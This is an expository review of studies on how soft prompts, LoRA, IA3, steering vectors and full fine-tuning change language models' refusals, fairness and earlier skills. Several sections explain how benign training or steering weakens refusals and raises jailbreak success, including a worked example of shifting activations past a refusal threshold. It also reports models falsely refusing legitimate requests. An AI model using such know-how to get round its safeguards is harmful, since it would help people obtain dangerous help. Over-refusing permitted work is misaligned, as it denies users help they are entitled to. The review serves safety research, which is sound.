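Taraghi and colleagues trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights on about 20,800 harmless conversations. They used Prompt-Tuning, P-Tuning, LoRA and IA3, which trains vectors that rescale keys, values and feed-forward activations. All four methods freeze the original weights. The researchers varied the data and training settings to produce 264 models, of which 235 worked well enough to assess.

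Each model then answered 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud. The safety score is the percentage of answers that a classifier judged safe. Before training, it was 94 for Llama, 92 for Gemma, 84 for Qwen and 55 for Mistral.

Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points across all 235 models, which could be due to chance, but the methods differed clearly. P-Tuning lowered safety in all 11 categories and Prompt-Tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each improved it in six. IA3's overall gain was statistically significant, and LoRA's narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Gemma became less safe in every category, while Llama changed little. When GPT-4.1 judged a sample of the answers again, the methods ranked in the same order.

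The researchers also trained 96 models on harmless coding examples. On average, safety fell about as much as in matching models trained on conversations, and the largest drops again came with prompt-based methods.

The fairness test consisted of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One describes a boy and a girl who stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, then asks who is bad at maths. With no further information, the right answer is "unknown". Accuracy on such ambiguous questions fell with every method except IA3. Over the whole test, accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality.

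In further runs, Taraghi and colleagues varied the size of the LoRA correction and the number of prompt vectors. The table shows average changes in percentage points.

| Method | Safety | Accuracy on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | −5.9 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 20 vectors | −6.3 | −9.4 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 100 vectors | −13.2 | −32.8 |
| P-Tuning, 20 vectors | −15.3 | −21.6 |
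| P-Tuning, 50 vectors | +2.3 | −24.0 |
| P-Tuning, 100 vectors | +2.6 | −22.3 |

P-Tuning's effect on safety reversed when prompts were longer, so its poor result in all 11 categories may apply only to prompts of 20 vectors. P-Tuning damaged fairness much more consistently.

The prompts may also have been badly trained. The learning rates were 0.00002 and 0.001, while Lester and colleagues needed 0.3 for good results with T5. At such low rates, the vectors may have stayed close to their starting values, and some of the harm may come from putting nearly arbitrary vectors in front of every request. Consistent with this, 13 of the 19 models excluded because they conversed poorly were Llama models with Prompt-Tuning. Because of these exclusions, Llama's apparent stability under Prompt-Tuning is based on very few models.

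The study shows that freezing a model's weights does not guarantee safe behaviour. It did not include full-parameter fine-tuning, so it can't show whether soft prompts are riskier than ordinary weight training.

### How a prompt can change refusals

A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its own turn. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, read the model's activations at the end of the request and at the last fixed token, just before the answer begins. Activations at the first position show whether the request is harmful, and those at the second track the model's inclination to refuse.

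Let *h* be the activation just before the answer and *r* a unit vector pointing towards refusal. Suppose *r*·*h* averages 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, and the model refuses when *r*·*h* exceeds 0.5. A soft prompt that lowers *r*·*h* by 0.6 takes a typical harmful request from 1.0 to 0.4. The model then complies, even though its weights are unchanged and it may still represent the request as harmful.

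A steering vector can do the same thing by accident:

$$r\cdot(h+\alpha v)=r\cdot h+\alpha\,(r\cdot v)$$

If *r*·*v* is −0.2 and the strength α is 3, the shift is again −0.6, even though *v* is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that computed vectors for various behaviours raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The paper attributes this to overlap between the vectors and the model's internal representation of refusal.

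The shift can also make a model safer. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that written safety prompts move requests towards refusal. Arif and colleagues trained soft prompts that made models refuse every harmful request in their test. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that their prompts bypassed the models' safeguards, but they did not examine activations, so this explanation remains untested for soft prompts trained on harmless data.

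### Preventative steering and refusals

Preventative steering changes the weights, and those changes remain after the vector is removed. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit from November 2026, measured their effect on refusals for two traits, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on data showing each trait, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. They do not specify whether they trained all the weights or only a LoRA correction.

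The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, that succeeded after the vector was gone.

| Model | Hallucination: no steering | Hallucination: strength 3 | Sycophancy: no steering | Sycophancy: strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 48 | 48 |

The hallucination vector made all three models much safer but had less effect on hallucination, its intended target. At strength 3, hallucination scores were still 70% or higher. General knowledge scores on MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the change in refusals.

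The training data explains part of this. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on hallucinations and 8% after training on sycophancy, so the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals by itself. A model that learns to answer every question confidently, even when it doesn't know the answer, may also become less willing to refuse requests. If the vector supplied some of the willingness to answer during training, the weights needed to change less to produce it. This explanation is plausible, but the audit did not test it. The audit also gives no HarmBench scores for the original models, so we can't tell whether steering only prevented damage or made the models safer than before.

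The sycophancy vector had small effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. Qwen2.5-14B's safety was unchanged on HarmBench and slightly better on a second test, but on XSTest its rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Results for the hallucination vector were also worse on XSTest, where unsafe compliance levelled off at 25–30% for the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% for the larger one.

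Each result comes from a single run, without confidence intervals. On Llama, the HarmBench rate fell to 14.5% at strength 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at strength 3, which may be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are too large and consistent to dismiss as noise, but the sycophancy results could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The researchers did not test whether the steered models also refused harmless requests more often.

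### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

Unlike Taraghi and colleagues, Cao and colleagues compared LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning. They trained two models on 1,600 examples from each of three harmless instruction datasets, once with rank-16 LoRA on the attention weights and once by updating all the weights. The table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each model complied with, averaged over three runs.

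| Model | Training data | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca (general) | 0.7 | 46.9 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly (general) | 0.7 | 45.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code-Alpaca (coding) | 0.7 | 38.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 3.1 | 25.6 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 3.1 | 28.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Code-Alpaca | 3.1 | 28.4 | 62.1 |

Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA in every row of the table, but LoRA's damage was also serious. Llama declined to explain how to rob a bank before training, but after LoRA training on Alpaca it began its answer with a numbered plan. The researchers did not compare how well the two methods learned the training tasks, so LoRA may have done less harm partly because it learned less.

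How much LoRA training weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Training on school mathematics weakened them substantially in only one of eight models, and training on medical exam questions did so in none.

Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's activations, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of the eight models. On activations from the end of the request, the classifiers still separated the two almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning weakens the link between detecting harm and refusing.

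These LoRA results seem to contradict those of Taraghi and colleagues, who found that LoRA tended to make models safer. The main experiments used different data, with long, cleaned conversations in one study and short instructions in the other. Both studies also used the same kind of coding data, but Cao and colleagues trained on it with a learning rate ten times higher and a larger LoRA correction, which probably explains some of the disagreement. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a favourable result, in which LoRA training on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. LoRA can therefore preserve refusals, but a developer has to test whether it did.

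### Losing earlier skills

Full fine-tuning can also erase ordinary abilities. In the ProMoT experiments, a fully fine-tuned model answered translation requests with "True" or "False". Many developers expect LoRA to cause less forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this by training BERT, a small older model, on several language tasks in turn. BERT lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. However, its final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so LoRA preserved old skills partly by learning new ones less well.

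Other experiments did not find this advantage. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), models learned from official clinical guidelines, and their average accuracy on unrelated tests fell by 1.9 points with full fine-tuning and 6.0 with LoRA. With more varied training text, the losses were 4.7 and 7.7 points. The ability LoRA harmed most was following detailed instructions. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the two methods caused about equal forgetting. The researchers suspect that models that can already translate need to change less for translation than for coding or mathematics.

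Using full fine-tuning to teach a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can weaken its reasoning, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA avoids this loss. LoRA therefore looks like a sensible first choice for adding refusals, but it does not seem to protect against forgetting in general.

### Text by and about minority groups

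Detoxification can teach a model to avoid minority groups and dialects along with insults if the toxicity labels it trains on are biased. Suppose 10% of online comments are toxic, and a minority group's name appears in 5% of the toxic comments and 1% of the others. Then 36% of comments containing the name are toxic, so a classifier can reduce its errors by treating the name itself as a sign of toxicity. Annotators who don't know African-American English also tend to mistake it for abuse.

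In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how detoxifying GPT-2 Medium changes its perplexity on harmless tweets. They compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in white-aligned English, and also collected tweets that mention minority identities. PPLM, one of the methods tested, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust activations as the model writes. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.

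Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on white-aligned English. Perplexity on African-American English was originally about three times higher, and at the strongest setting of GeDi it was almost 400 times higher. Fine-tuning on non-toxic text also affected African-American English disproportionately, so methods that change the weights have this problem too. Crowd workers found that all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject after a prompt in African-American English.

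*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in 1.4-billion-weight models trained from scratch on filtered web text. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for text about female actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

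The same bias can distort toxicity scores. After strong detoxification, the Perspective API still scored some continuations above 0.75, but human raters judged most of them harmless. In the most heavily filtered model, 30% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Average loss can also hide the problem. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's outputs, the loss on a document of *n* tokens rises by at most

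$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

per token. For ε = 0.01 and *n* = 100, that is only 0.046. A filter could reject nearly all text about one group and barely change the average.

Xu and colleagues expected prompts and control tokens to inherit the bias, because it comes from the labels. The soft-prompt methods trained on Jigsaw's comments and the control-token methods that rely on toxicity classifiers carry the same risk, but their developers mostly did not test for it.

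*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, which score replies during preference training, were less accurate on text in African-American dialect and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the average loss of accuracy at 4%. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused 3–32% of requests to rewrite hate speech politely, and refused more often when the hate speech targeted certain groups.

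Some evidence also favours safety training. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared a safety-trained Llama model with an uncensored version and found that the readability of answers differed more between dialects in the uncensored one. None of these studies repeats the 2021 experiments with current detoxification methods, so the size of the problem today is uncertain.

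### Undoing the changes

A developer who finds one of these side effects can remove a soft prompt, a steering vector or an unmerged LoRA correction. Subtracting a merged correction may leave small rounding differences, so keeping a copy of the original weights is safer.

Undoing full fine-tuning requires the old checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before training. Restoring it also discards everything useful the model has learned since. The same is true of joint training with control tokens, and of preventative steering or inoculation prompting, when they change all the weights. Selecting a different token or leaving out the vector does not restore the earlier weights. If the developer has already published the new weights, other people may keep using them.

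When a model's safety depends on the prompt, easy removal is a weakness because anyone who runs the model can leave the prompt out. Safety training in the weights takes more effort to remove, but often not much. In the LoRA runs where refusals weakened, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after only 200 harmless training examples.
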